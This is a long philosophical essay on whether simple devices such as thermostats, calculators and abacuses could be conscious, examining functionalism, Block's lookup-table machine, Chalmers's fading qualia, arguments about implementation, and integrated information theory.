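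Most people find it hard to believe that the nation would have experiences of its own, in addition to those of its citizens. Block concludes that functionalism is too "liberal", meaning that it attributes minds to things without them. He doesn't claim that this refutes functionalism, but he thinks we should reject a doctrine with such an absurd consequence unless functionalists can give independent reasons to believe it.

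One objection is that the nation would be too slow to have a mind. Block answers that we might meet intelligent beings who seemed motionless until we watched them on time-lapse film. The same answer would apply to an abacus, which would be far slower. If a person made one bead move per second, and simulating a brain took only one move per neuron per millisecond, simulating one second of brain activity would take about 2.7 million years.

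Paul and Patricia Churchland object to the size of the nation instead. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports that they put the number of people needed at 10^30,000,000 or more. Nobody can imagine such a crowd, so our intuitions about it may be worthless. The number is less surprising given that a single machine table lists every state of the whole system, and even a hundred million on-off units have about 10^30,000,000 possible combinations. But the objection doesn't apply to the version with one person per neuron, which needs only about 85 billion people.

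A better reply is to point out again that a brain, a lump of grey tissue, doesn't seem any more likely to have experiences. Block answers that we at least know from our own case that brains can have them. He adds that if the body screams, the best explanation is that people designed the system to imitate us, so the scream isn't good evidence of pain.

Both of Block's points are correct, but they take away evidence that the nation is conscious without showing that it isn't. Chalmers suggests imagining the nation sped up a million times and shrunk to the size of a head. It would then look much like a brain, with tiny people in place of neurons. He grants that this leaves the question open and that a functionalist needs a further argument.

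### Fading qualia

Chalmers uses a thought experiment about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. In it, surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. The person's behaviour stays the same, and the end result is a robot with no neurons but the same functional organisation as the original person.

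If this robot has no experience, the person's experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way. Chalmers rejects a sudden loss because replacing a single neuron, or even a few of its molecules, would then eliminate a whole field of rich experience. He knows of no fundamental law of nature with that kind of jump.

If experience fades instead, the series should include someone about halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe says the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he sees only a dull pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise of the crowd but hears only a faint rumble. He is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes Joe's experience wouldn't fade and the robot would be fully conscious.

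This argument resembles the regress argument, but it doesn't depend on the premise that a small change can never end consciousness. Chalmers allows for a continuous series and argues that the middle cases are implausible because Joe would be so badly mistaken.

Searle had suggested that the patient might instead realise they are going blind and try to say so, but hear their own voice reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this new belief, because the remaining neurons behave exactly as before and the chips do only what the neurons they replaced would have done.

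Some blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers thinks they are a poor comparison because their ability to form beliefs is damaged, while Joe's is intact.

He thinks the only tenable reply is to accept that either Joe is mistaken about his experience or experience vanishes suddenly. The first option is less strange to someone who already thinks that neurons matter. All our evidence that healthy people are roughly right about their experiences comes from people with brains made of neurons. If neurons produce experience, and chips can produce the same judgments without it, we should expect those judgments to become unreliable as chips replace neurons. The argument is therefore weaker against someone like Seth than against someone with no view about the hardware.

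Chalmers extends the argument to Block's nation. We could enlarge and slow down the silicon system until it covered many square miles, then have people take over from the chips one at a time. If experience faded at any point, there would again be someone like Joe.

The argument is harder to apply to animals. A mouse presumably makes no judgments about its own experience, so a mouse with a half-silicon brain could have fading experiences without being wrong about them. To conclude that a silicon mouse would be conscious, Chalmers has to assume that the law he infers from human cases applies to mice too.

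### Block's giant lookup table

The previous examples change the hardware but keep the organisation the same. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block changes the organisation while keeping the behavior the same. He argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, though that processing need not be human. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently.

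Ned Block's 1981 example is a machine that can hold a sensible conversation by looking up each reply. Its builders have stored a reply for everything that anyone could say to it, given the conversation so far. A calculator could add in the same way. A table of all the sums of two single digits has 100 entries, and a table for two numbers of up to eight digits has 10^16. With the larger table, a calculator could give correct answers without ever carrying a one.

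Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version that controls a whole body. A computer running an enormous spreadsheet replaces the brain. The three columns of each sheet list possible patterns of sensory signals, the movement to make in response to each, and the number of the sheet to open next. Opening a new sheet lets the machine respond differently to the same signal later, so it can behave as if it had learned something. Philosophers call this machine "Blockhead".

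Pelczar notes that a Blockhead brain would need more resources than the physical universe contains, so no one could build one. Even with only ten possible inputs at each moment, there are 10^20 possible histories after twenty moments.

Block thinks such a machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. If he is right, behaving exactly like an intelligent person isn't enough for intelligence. His argument is about thought, but Chalmers treats it as plausible that the lookup table isn't conscious either.

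Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent but thinks its use of language shows this, whatever its internal processes are. The machine only repeats what its programmers told it to say, like a man courting someone with lines of poetry that a friend whispers to him. This reply works only if repeating stored answers counts as a feature of the machine's behavior. But the machine's words are exactly those an intelligent speaker would have used, so we seem to need to know where they came from to judge that it isn't intelligent, as Block argued.

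### Pelczar's liberal view

Pelczar thinks that Blockhead has a mind just like that of the person it replaced. He divides a brain into an outer layer of sensory and motor neurons and the wiring between them. On his view, which he calls "perimetric functionalism", the mind depends on which states the outer layer is in and how its inputs affect its outputs. The wiring matters only because it produces this pattern.

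This view differs from behaviorism because a completely paralysed person's brain still has the right pattern even though the body can't move. If surgeons connected a sane person's brain to the muscles so that the body acted insanely, the person would still be sane.

Pelczar starts with beliefs, desires and intelligence. We think of a belief as whatever directly causes the behavior we associate with it, and he says that the brain's input-output properties cause that behavior. He adds that natural selection favored brains both for their intelligence and for how they made bodies respond to the world, so he concludes that these are the same thing.

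Neither argument is decisive. A glass breaks easily because of the bonds between its molecules, and we might say that a brain responds as it does because of its wiring. Natural selection could also have favoured intelligence for its effects on behaviour even if intelligence is a particular way of producing those effects. Pelczar recognises this possibility and asks his opponents to explain why it should matter how the behaviour is produced.

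David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson answer that Blockhead's responses are mostly written down in advance. In reply, Pelczar imagines a demon who, before a person is born, writes down every way the person's brain could respond, and then uses these notes to move the brain from each state to the next. Pelczar says the person would still have beliefs. That seems right, but the person's brain still passes through all its usual internal states, while Blockhead has nothing corresponding to most of them.

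For consciousness, Pelczar adapts another argument from Chalmers, known as "dancing qualia". Chalmers imagines a switch that transfers control back and forth between part of a brain and a silicon copy of it. If the copy produced different experiences, the person's experiences would change every time somebody flipped the switch, but the person wouldn't notice.

In Pelczar's version, a spreadsheet replaces the visual cortex, copying only its inputs and outputs. He argues that the patient's beliefs stay the same, and that a sane, sober person couldn't fail to notice their visual experience repeatedly vanishing and coming back. So he thinks vision must be the same with the spreadsheet as with the cortex. He says similar arguments apply to other kinds of experience, and concludes that Blockhead would be fully conscious.

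The argument is fairly strong when only the visual cortex is replaced, because the parts of the brain that form most of the patient's beliefs remain. It is weaker when the whole brain is replaced. If beliefs require a certain inner organisation, they disappear when a spreadsheet replaces the parts that have it, so there is no longer anyone who could be mistaken about an experience.

But functionalists who require this organisation also face a difficulty. Chalmers allows each chip in his replacement brain to work by looking up its responses in a table. Suppose engineers merge two neighbouring tables into one that gives the same responses, then merge that one with a third, and so on until a single table controls the body. Chalmers doubts that we could reach such a table by small steps, but merging seems to provide them in principle. He also says that the table wouldn't make the same judgments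 as the person. This reply still works, but it implies that the person's beliefs disappear somewhere along the series, so he has to say where or accept borderline cases of belief.

### What this means for calculators

Suppose two calculators have the same keys and display, but one adds with a circuit that carries digits and the other looks up every answer in a table. Functionalists who require the right inner organisation can treat the two differently in principle, but they can still deny that either has a mind like ours, because neither is organised anything like a brain. This argument doesn't depend on what the calculators are made of, so they would say the same about one made of beads.

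Pelczar doesn't discuss calculators, but what he says about resemblance seems to imply that the difference between the two calculators doesn't matter. His view places few limits on what happens inside a machine, but the machine's inputs and outputs must resemble a brain's for his argument to imply that it has a mind like ours. A calculator receives a few keystrokes and displays some digits, so its inputs and outputs have almost nothing in common with a brain's.

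Neither view rules out a much simpler experience. The fading qualia argument shows at most that copying a conscious system's organisation preserves its experience, and a calculator isn't a copy of anything we know to be conscious. Pelczar likewise starts from human brains and extends his conclusions to things that resemble them. He imagines finding living alien brains in vats on a spacecraft, with inputs and outputs unlike any we know, and says we couldn't use his theory to work out what they were thinking. Other evidence on the spacecraft would at least suggest that they had minds, but we have no such evidence about a calculator.

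## When an object counts as computing

A functionalist who thinks that running a certain program is enough for consciousness has to know whether a device runs that program to say whether it is conscious. A program is an abstract set of rules for going from one state to the next, and implementation is the relation a physical device must have to those rules to count as running the program. If implementation is very easy, a rock might run the same program as a brain, and the functionalist would have no reason to treat them differently.

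### Putnam's theorem and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam, who helped found functionalism, came to think that implementation is that easy. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as the thermostat with its three-row table. An open system is anything its surroundings can affect, so rocks and walls count.

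Putnam's proof relies on the principle that an ordinary object is never in the same total physical state twice, since radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts this principle and sets out the rest of the argument. Putnam takes a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He defines "A" as being in any of the physical states the rock is in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "B" as being in any of those from the other minutes. Under these definitions the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does. We could do the same for any other object and any automaton without inputs.

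Putnam makes a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He argues that an object realises such an automaton if its outputs depend on its inputs in the right way, whatever happens inside. This would still be a serious problem for functionalists who think inner organisation matters. A calculator that carries digits and one that looks up every answer would realise the same automata, because they give the same answers.

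Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. He argued that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar. In his view, physics alone doesn't determine what an object computes, so an observer has to assign a computation to it.

### A rock that matches a thermostat

Suppose the thermostat described at the start is resting at 12:00 and then gets readings of 18 °C, 20 °C and 22 °C, one a minute. It turns the heating on, leaves it on, and turns it off. Meanwhile, a rock outside is warming in the sun.

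| Time | Room | Thermostat | Rock's temperature | Our label for the rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | | resting | 14.0 °C | "resting" |
| 12:01 | 18 °C | heating | 14.2 °C | "heating" |
| 12:02 | 20 °C | heating | 14.5 °C | "heating" |
| 12:03 | 22 °C | resting | 14.9 °C | "resting" |

We have defined "heating" for the rock as being at 14.2 °C or 14.5 °C, and "resting" as being at 14.0 °C or 14.9 °C. The rock therefore goes through the same states as the thermostat in the same order. We used only the fact that the rock's temperature was different each time. With other labels, the same temperatures would match three steps of a calculator.

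The definitions are odd because 14.0 °C and 14.9 °C have nothing in common that 14.2 °C lacks. Chalmers doesn't base his reply on this oddness, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would solve the problem.

### Chalmers's two requirements

Chalmers argues instead that an object implements an automaton only if it would also have followed the rules in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have cooled to 14.1 °C, for which we have no label. If the room had been at 26 °C at 12:02, the thermostat would have started cooling, but the rock would still have reached 14.5 °C, which we labelled "heating", and we labelled none of its temperatures "cooling". The thermostat's table has fifteen squares, and our labels match only the three that came up in this run.

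Chalmers then tries to repair Putnam's argument. To make the transitions reliable, he adds a clock, which goes through its states whatever the surroundings do. He also adds a dial, which stays at whatever setting someone gives it and so provides spare states for the parts of the automaton that don't come up. He proves that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and he thinks most physical objects contain both. But he doesn't think this matters much for the mind, because an automaton without inputs only runs through a fixed series of states, which a videotape of his life could also do.

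A similar trick works for automata with inputs if the object keeps a record of every input it has received. A device could, for example, print each temperature reading on a roll of paper. We can define "heating" as having any roll whose readings would have left the thermostat heating, and define "resting" and "cooling" in the same way. The device's internal states then pass the first test, because a reading of 26 °C would have produced a roll that counts as "cooling". Chalmers's example is a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives. With a dial and a record of its inputs, it also implements a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

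He therefore adds a second requirement, about the structure within each state. He describes a computation as a "combinatorial state automaton", whose overall state consists of several parts, with a rule for how each part changes. To implement it, an object must have a separate physical region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require in every combination of their states, including those that never occur.

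The thermostat's controller has two parts, a heater switch and a cooler switch, and is "resting" when both are off. Each switch responds only to the temperature and its own present setting. Our rock fails this test because a single temperature determines the labels for both switches. Dividing the rock in half wouldn't help, since neither half would respond correctly to a different reading.

The second requirement isn't very demanding for a device this simple. The two switches don't affect each other, so two paper recorders, one for each switch, could meet it. They still wouldn't count as a thermostat, because Chalmers's account requires the right outputs as well as the right internal states, and the recorders don't turn a heater on. The output requirement excludes most objects that have the right internal states but aren't thermostats.

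The requirement is much harder to satisfy trivially when the parts interact, because each recorder would have to copy the records of all the others at every step. With three parts, the records triple in length each time, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times their original length. A fake brain built this way would outgrow the known universe in a fraction of a second. Chalmers admits that such a system is still logically possible and that his account wrongly counts it as an implementation.

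On this account, Searle is right that an observer can choose among several correct descriptions of the same object. Every object implements a trivial one-state automaton, and one computer can run two programs at once. But choosing a description doesn't make it correct, and the wall almost certainly doesn't have the causal organisation that WordStar requires.

### Bishop's reductio

The computer scientist Mark Bishop designed an argument to avoid these objections. Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, a paper from 2002, gives up Putnam's claim that a rock implements a whole automaton. He claims only that it matches one run of the automaton on one known series of inputs. The argument goes as follows:

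1. Suppose that a robot has experiences purely because its computer runs a certain program.
2. Over a limited period and with known inputs, the computer goes through one fixed series of states.
3. Over the same period, any open physical system goes through a series of states that we can map onto the computer's.
4. So any open physical system has the robot's experiences during that period.
5. This is a form of panpsychism, which is implausible given what we know about the physical world.
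6. So we should reject the supposition in step 1.

Bishop illustrates step 2 with a machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights in one of its three positions. A full description has to cover both settings of the brake, but once we know the brake is off, we know the wheel will repeat positions 1, 2, 3. For step 3, *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds* (Bishop, 2004) maps a three-state automaton onto a cup of tea. Bishop argues that if the robot is happy because of its program, then the tea is happy too.

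A panpsychist won't accept step 5 as it stands, but may still want to avoid this kind of panpsychism. Chalmers's unrestricted principle would put only simple experiences in a thermostat and in systems inside a rock. But Bishop's cup of tea would have the experiences of every robot whose run we could map onto it, including happy and miserable experiences at the same time. The essayist Brian Tomasik accepts that all physical processes compute, which is a weaker claim than saying that every process computes everything.

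Douglas Hofstadter called an earlier mapping of this sort "not science" because we can construct it only after the run, when we know which states to match. Bishop replies that we could run the robot a second time with the same inputs. We would then know its states in advance, and knowing them could hardly change what the robot experiences. He is right about that, but we may still suspect that the computation comes entirely from whoever labels the states, not from the object.

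Another objection, from Peter Fletcher, is that going through the right states once isn't enough. A machine recognises a particular word only if it would have responded differently to other words. Bishop answers that recognising a word is an ability, while having an experience isn't. This may be true of experience in general, but step 1 supposes that the robot's experience comes from running a program, and running a program seems to be such an ability. If so, the tea doesn't run the program, and step 4 doesn't follow. So Bishop also has to show that how a system would have responded to inputs it never receives makes no difference to its experience.

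### Deleting the unused branches

To show this, Bishop adapts Chalmers's fading qualia argument. He starts with a robot that sees something red and has a vivid experience of red. Its program contains many branches, such as "if the input is above zero, go to state B, otherwise go to state C". If we know the input will be 1, we can replace this with "go to state B" without changing anything the robot does on this run. We repeat this until no branches remain and the program is a fixed list of states.

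If the final robot has no experience, then the original robot's experience must have faded or suddenly disappeared as we deleted instructions it was never going to use. Bishop finds both options implausible. He concludes that the last robot has the same experience as the first, and that counterfactuals (facts about what would have happened with different inputs) "cannot count", as he puts it in the title of his published rejoinder to Chalmers.

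Chalmers objected in conversation that the final robot is insensitive to its inputs and merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers that a fault could also make a robot insensitive to its inputs, by leaving the stored image from its camera permanently red. He thinks this robot would still experience red, because its program and the data it reads would be unchanged.

This answer doesn't work against Chalmers's account. The faulty robot can no longer respond to changes in the scene, but its program would still respond to a different stored image. Chalmers says something similar about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brains would still respond to stimulation of the visual cortex even though their eyes and ears don't send signals. Deleting the branches removes the program's sensitivity to the stored image as well.

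The comparison with fading qualia is also imperfect, because Chalmers's half-silicon Joe keeps his functional organisation while Bishop's robot loses some with every deletion. By the end, as with Pelczar's spreadsheet, there may be no subject left who could be mistaken about its own experience.

Bishop also claims that the deletions could affect experience only through some non-physical influence. But each branch is physically present in the computer's memory, so deleting it makes a physical difference. It would still be odd if changing a part that isn't doing anything affected experience.

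### Maudlin's Olympia

Tim Maudlin had already questioned the same point in "Computation and Consciousness" (1989). He imagines a machine, Olympia, that goes through the states of a supposedly conscious program on one particular input. An arm travels along a row of water troughs, filling and emptying them in a preset order. On its own, Olympia would do the same thing whatever the input, so it doesn't run the program.

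Maudlin then attaches extra parts that would take over if the input were different. The machine now responds correctly to every input, so it runs the program. But on the actual input the extra parts stay still. If we jam the extra parts, the machine no longer runs the program, even though everything that moves during the run moves as before.

We could build a similar device at home from a heater, a timer and a thermostat. The timer turns the heater on at 12:01 and off at 12:03, and the thermostat takes over only if the room's temperature departs from the expected readings. On a day when it never does, the timer does all the switching, and the same things happen in the room even if the thermostat is jammed. But the device controls the room's temperature only if the thermostat can take over.

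This is not troubling for temperature control, because a device can control a temperature without having to correct it. Experience seems different. Maudlin finds it hard to believe that jamming a motionless part could change what a machine is experiencing. If experience depends only on what physically happens at the time, and running a program also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, then running a program can't be what makes the machine conscious.

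*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes the philosopher Colin Klein's supporting evidence from anaesthesia. Anaesthetics presumably remove consciousness by blocking neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent. This is some evidence that activity matters, but it can't show that idle parts don't matter, since nobody has tested an anaesthetic that affects only idle neurons. Integrated information theorists hold that idle parts do matter.

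A functionalist can accept that idle parts matter to experience. This is consistent, but the functionalist then has to explain why something that never happens should affect how a system feels. The alternative is to look for a kind of organisation that depends only on what actually happens, which makes it much harder to exclude the rock.

### The thermostat, the calculator and the abacus

Despite this dispute about idle parts, Chalmers's conditions separate the three devices fairly clearly. A thermostat implements the three-row table because its own parts move it from state to state. If someone warms its metal strip with a hairdryer at 12:01, the cooler comes on, whether or not anyone has written the table down.

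A calculator also works through a sum by itself once someone has pressed the keys. We can describe its circuits in more than one way. Campero and colleagues give the example of a logic gate whose output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. If 5 volts stands for "true" and 0 volts for "false", this is an AND gate, because the output is true only when both inputs are. If we swap the labels, it is an OR gate, because the output is true whenever at least one input is. The voltages affect one another in the same way under both descriptions, so a functionalist who cares about causal organisation doesn't have to choose between them.

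The abacus is different because its beads stay where the user leaves them. In Chalmers's terms it is a dial, with 10^13 settings if it has thirteen rods. Without a user, it implements only automata that remain in whatever state they start in, so it hardly computes.

An abacus together with a trained user can satisfy Chalmers's conditions. The user carries when adding 5 to a rod that shows 7, but would not have carried if the rod had shown 2. What would have happened depends on the user's training as much as on the beads. Someone who had learned a different rule would perform a different computation on the same abacus, and someone who often forgot to carry would not add reliably. Lambek proved that an idealised abacus can compute anything a computer can, but his proof also assumes that someone or something follows the instructions.

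Chalmers discusses a similar case, Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook and moving symbols about. Chalmers replies that there are two computing systems in the room, the person's brain and the system of marks on paper, and that we should expect each to have its own mind if the program is of the right kind. The beads of an abacus likewise have a causal organisation distinct from that of the user's brain, though they affect one another through the user's eyes and hands. A functionalist can therefore say that a vast abacus with a patient user might have its own mind. An ordinary abacus used to add 7 and 5 has far too little organisation for that.

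On another view, every computation needs a user. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, discuss a definition by Horsman and colleagues on which computing is the use of a physical system to model something abstract. Somebody or something has to encode a problem in the system and decode the result. This fits the abacus very well. It also implies that when a cat steps on a calculator's keys, the calculator isn't computing anything unless something else encodes a problem and decodes the result, even if the chip goes through exactly the same states as when a person uses it.

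### Whether computing needs an interpreter

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that all computation of this symbolic kind depends on an interpreter. He says continuous physical processes don't come divided into symbols, so a conscious "mapmaker" has to sort them into a finite set of meaningful states. Ma and Kanai report his example of a changing voltage that we could read as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as stock-market prices. Lerchner concludes that computation can't produce consciousness, because a conscious being has to exist before any computation can.

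Ma and Kanai agree that labels depend on an observer but deny that everything about a computation does. They separate three tasks: choosing labels, choosing which variables and boundaries to study, and finding the level of detail at which the system's own causes operate. No choice of labels can be mistaken, since we could call the thermostat's three states "do", "re" and "mi" and predict its behaviour just as well. But a simple test would disprove the claim that its heater comes on at 30 °C. The voltage example shows that labels are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that causes are.

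Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner against this kind of reply. They consider theories that identify a computation with the organised workings of a physical mechanism. They argue that two different mechanisms can perform the same computation, so the computation must be an abstract type that both belong to, and somebody has to decide which things belong to it. But weighing more than a kilogram is also an abstract type to which very different things belong, and people had to choose the kilogram as a unit. Whether a rock weighs more than a kilogram doesn't depend on anybody's interpretation.

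We can draw a thermostat's boundary around the metal strip, the strip and its switches, or the whole loop that includes the heater and the air in the room. Ma and Kanai propose two conditions that a computation must meet to be relevant to consciousness. First, the relevant property can't depend on labels. Second, the system must have several variables that constrain one another, and must respond in characteristic ways when someone changes them. They find that a bimetallic strip fails the second condition because it has just one variable at this level of description.

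The whole loop seems to come closer to meeting Ma and Kanai's conditions, because changing the room's temperature, the switch or the heater changes what the others do next. Ma and Kanai don't discuss this larger system, and they say their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a computation to matter to consciousness. Even if the loop met them, it would only remain a candidate.

Ma and Kanai accept that an investigator has to choose the boundary, but they think experiments can show some choices to be wrong. This works when a boundary leads to false predictions, but here all three boundaries can give true predictions, about the strip, the controller and the room. They may mark out three different systems, of which only the largest is a candidate for consciousness. But that system includes a heater and a roomful of air, so it isn't what most people mean when they ask whether a thermostat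 is conscious.

Thermostats might have experience even if Lerchner is right about computation. He ties consciousness to a system's physical constitution and allows that an artificial system could have the right one. Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends more specifically on metabolism and self-maintenance, which would exclude all three devices. A panpsychist could accept everything Lerchner says about symbols and still hold that the metal in a thermostat's strip has experience, whatever anyone takes its bending to mean.

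## Integrated information theory on photodiodes, calculators and grids

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, tries to give the kind of complete answer that Albantakis, one of its later developers, asks of any theory of consciousness. It sets no minimum size or complexity for a conscious system. Under IIT, whether a system is conscious depends on a calculation of how strongly its parts act on one another, so a system of two parts can count as conscious even when a machine with billions of parts does not.

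The theory starts from experience rather than from brains. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) list five features that they think every possible experience has: it exists for its own subject, is one specific experience, is a single whole, has definite borders, and has a structure. They turn each feature into a requirement for physical systems. For example, because an experience exists for its own subject, a conscious system must have effects on itself. Because an experience is a single whole, those effects must not split into the separate effects of the system's parts. They think meeting all the requirements is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so they can't answer the small network argument by saying that consciousness needs something more.

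### Cutting a system at its weakest point

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the units, each of which is either on or off. Put them into every combination of states and record how likely each next state is.
2. Take the state that the system is in now, and find how strongly it constrains the state just before and the state just after.
3. Cut the system by replacing the signals along some of its connections with random noise, and measure how much weaker the constraints become.
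4. Do the same for every possible cut. The loss at the weakest cut is φs, the system's integrated information.
5. Compare this φs with that of every other set of units that overlaps the system. Only the set with the highest value is conscious, and IIT calls it a complex.

In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) call the record from the first step a transition probability matrix. It resembles the thermostat's machine table, with probabilities instead of fixed rules.

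Suppose a light sensor drives a switch, which copies the sensor's state one step later. The sensor is on now, so the switch will certainly be on next. If we cut the wire from the sensor to the switch and send the switch random signals, it has only an even chance of being on. That cut makes a difference of log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. Cutting in the other direction, from the switch to the sensor, makes a difference of 0 bits because no signal travels that way. φs is set by the cut that makes the least difference, so the pair's φs is 0.

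Suppose that two units, A and B, copy each other, and that A is on and B is off. At the next step, A will certainly be off and B on. If we cut the connection from A to B, the probability of that next state falls from 1 to 0.5, again a loss of 1 bit. Cutting the connection from B to A loses the same amount, so every cut loses information and φs is above zero. If each unit copied the other correctly only 90% of the time, a single cut would lower the probability from 0.81 to 0.45, a loss of about 0.85 bits. At 50%, neither unit would affect the other, and the loss would be zero.

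These simplified calculations cover only the next state. The full formula also covers the previous state, weights each loss by a probability and adjusts for how many connections a cut severs, so its values differ. It still gives zero for the one-way pair and a positive value for the loop.

The fifth step matters because many overlapping sets of units can have a φs above zero at once. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of six units with a φs of 0.15. Four of those units alone have a φs of 0.27, so the four are a complex and the six are not, although from outside the six appear to behave as one well-connected system.

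This step also gives IIT a sharp border without an arbitrary threshold. If an engineer gradually strengthened the links between the four units and the other two, the φs of all six might eventually exceed that of the four. At that point the larger set would become conscious in place of the smaller one. This law only compares two quantities, so Goff's argument against finely tuned laws doesn't rule it out.

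### The thermostat and the photodiode

The parts inside an old household thermostat's casing resemble the one-way pair, because no signal travels back along the wires to the strip. If we treat the thermostat as two units, a strip and a switch, its φs is 0.

The heater warms the air around the strip, so the larger loop of strip, switch, heater and room may have a φs above zero. But to be conscious, the loop would need a higher φs than every set of units it overlaps. These sets include small clusters of metal atoms, which act on each other far more directly than the heater acts on the strip through the air. One of these clusters probably has a higher φs than the loop, in which case the loop isn't conscious.

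However, the thermostat's switch has a trace of memory, because its present state affects its next one. The switch might therefore be a tiny complex by itself, but any experience would then belong to the switch and not to the thermostat as a whole.

These verdicts differ from what Chalmers's unrestricted principle implies. The sensor and switch have two information states by his count, and so two simple experiences. IIT requires a system to have effects on itself. Forty-four coins on a table score zero as a group because no coin affects any other. An abacus that nobody is using also scores zero as a whole, because cutting one rod off from the rest changes nothing. Chalmers's principle also allows several overlapping subjects in one brain, which IIT's fifth step forbids.

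A photodiode, an electronic component that responds to light, has long been the standard minimal example in integrated information theory. In early versions of the theory, a photodiode that could distinguish light from dark had a small amount of integrated information and therefore a small amount of consciousness. The computer scientist Aaronson writes in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that Tononi "cheerfully accepts" this conclusion for both photodiodes and thermostats.

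In the 2014 version, known as IIT 3.0, a device whose signals travel only one way has no consciousness, however complicated it is. A photodiode could be conscious if its designer added a memory unit that sent signals back to the sensor, because the two units would then act on each other, like A and B.

In the current version of the theory, a loop this small still has a φs above zero, but Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, write that such "mini complexes" shouldn't count as conscious in any meaningful sense. They compare a tiny amount of consciousness to a temperature of −270 °C, which is above absolute zero but not warm.

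The comparison supports a weaker claim than theirs. Something at −270 °C has a definite temperature, though a low one. If it is like anything at all to be the two units, they are conscious in the sense the regress argument uses.

### How much experience a small system could have

Once the calculation has found a complex, its second part describes the complex's experience. A group of units in the complex counts as a "distinction" if it has its own irreducible cause and effect within the complex. "Relations" join distinctions whose causes or effects overlap. Together, the distinctions and relations form a structure that IIT identifies with the experience. Each distinction and relation has its own measure of irreducibility, and these add up to Φ, which Albantakis and colleagues take as the quantity of consciousness.

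Tononi and Boly give upper limits for both. A complex of *n* units has at most 2^*n* − 1 distinctions, and at most 2^(2^*n* − 1) − 1 relations:

| Units | Most distinctions | Most relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 127 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,767 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 |

Real systems can fall far below these limits, but the table shows how two units can be conscious under the theory and still be separated from a person by an enormous gap. It also fits Chalmers's idea that the simplest experience would have almost no structure, though he reached that idea by counting the distinctions a system makes about its surroundings, while IIT is based on counting causes and effects inside the system.

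### A computer that simulates another system

A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour without reproducing its wiring. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) apply IIT to pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, and it completely simulates the other. Although the two are functionally equivalent, IIT implies that they don't have equivalent experiences. Findlay and colleagues show that this holds whatever function the simulated system performs. They conclude that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in the person's brain, without having the person's experience.

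Tononi and Boly explain that the computer "disintegrates" into many small modules. Each module has its own trivially small structure, which stays largely the same whatever the computer is simulating. They report that the result holds for computers of any size.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, had already suspected that computers would break up in this way. A logic gate takes signals from only a few other gates and sends signals to only a few. Engineers also build computers from modules joined by few wires, so a cut between two modules makes little difference. The small loops within the modules can have a higher φs than the whole machine, in which case they exclude it. Changing the program changes which memory cells are on, but not the wiring.

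IIT doesn't require living tissue for consciousness. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if it met the theory's requirements and its causal structure was very similar to a natural brain's. IIT is therefore compatible with Chalmers's claim that a person would stay conscious as surgeons replaced their neurons one by one, provided that each chip was a suitable unit and kept the neuron's physical connections. But if the surgeons instead sent every neuron's signals to one central computer, which calculated their responses one at a time, IIT implies that the person's experience would disappear as the computer took over, even though they would go on describing bright red and yellow uniforms. Defenders of IIT must accept either that someone like Joe could exist or that experience could stop suddenly, though they can explain the loss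 by the missing physical connections.

Functionalists can object that the central computer has the right organisation too. It keeps a separate region of memory for each simulated neuron, and these regions affect one another through the processor. On Chalmers's account of implementation, this may be enough. IIT, however, requires us to count all the computer's physical units, including those of the processor, and not only the ones that suit the argument. The theory does allow physical units to be grouped into larger ones, which we could try to match to the neurons, but Marshall and colleagues require each larger unit to have irreducible causal power of its own. Their reason is that a conscious system needs such power and so shouldn't be built from parts that lack it. A stretch of memory that changes only when the processor writes to it probably doesn't meet this requirement.

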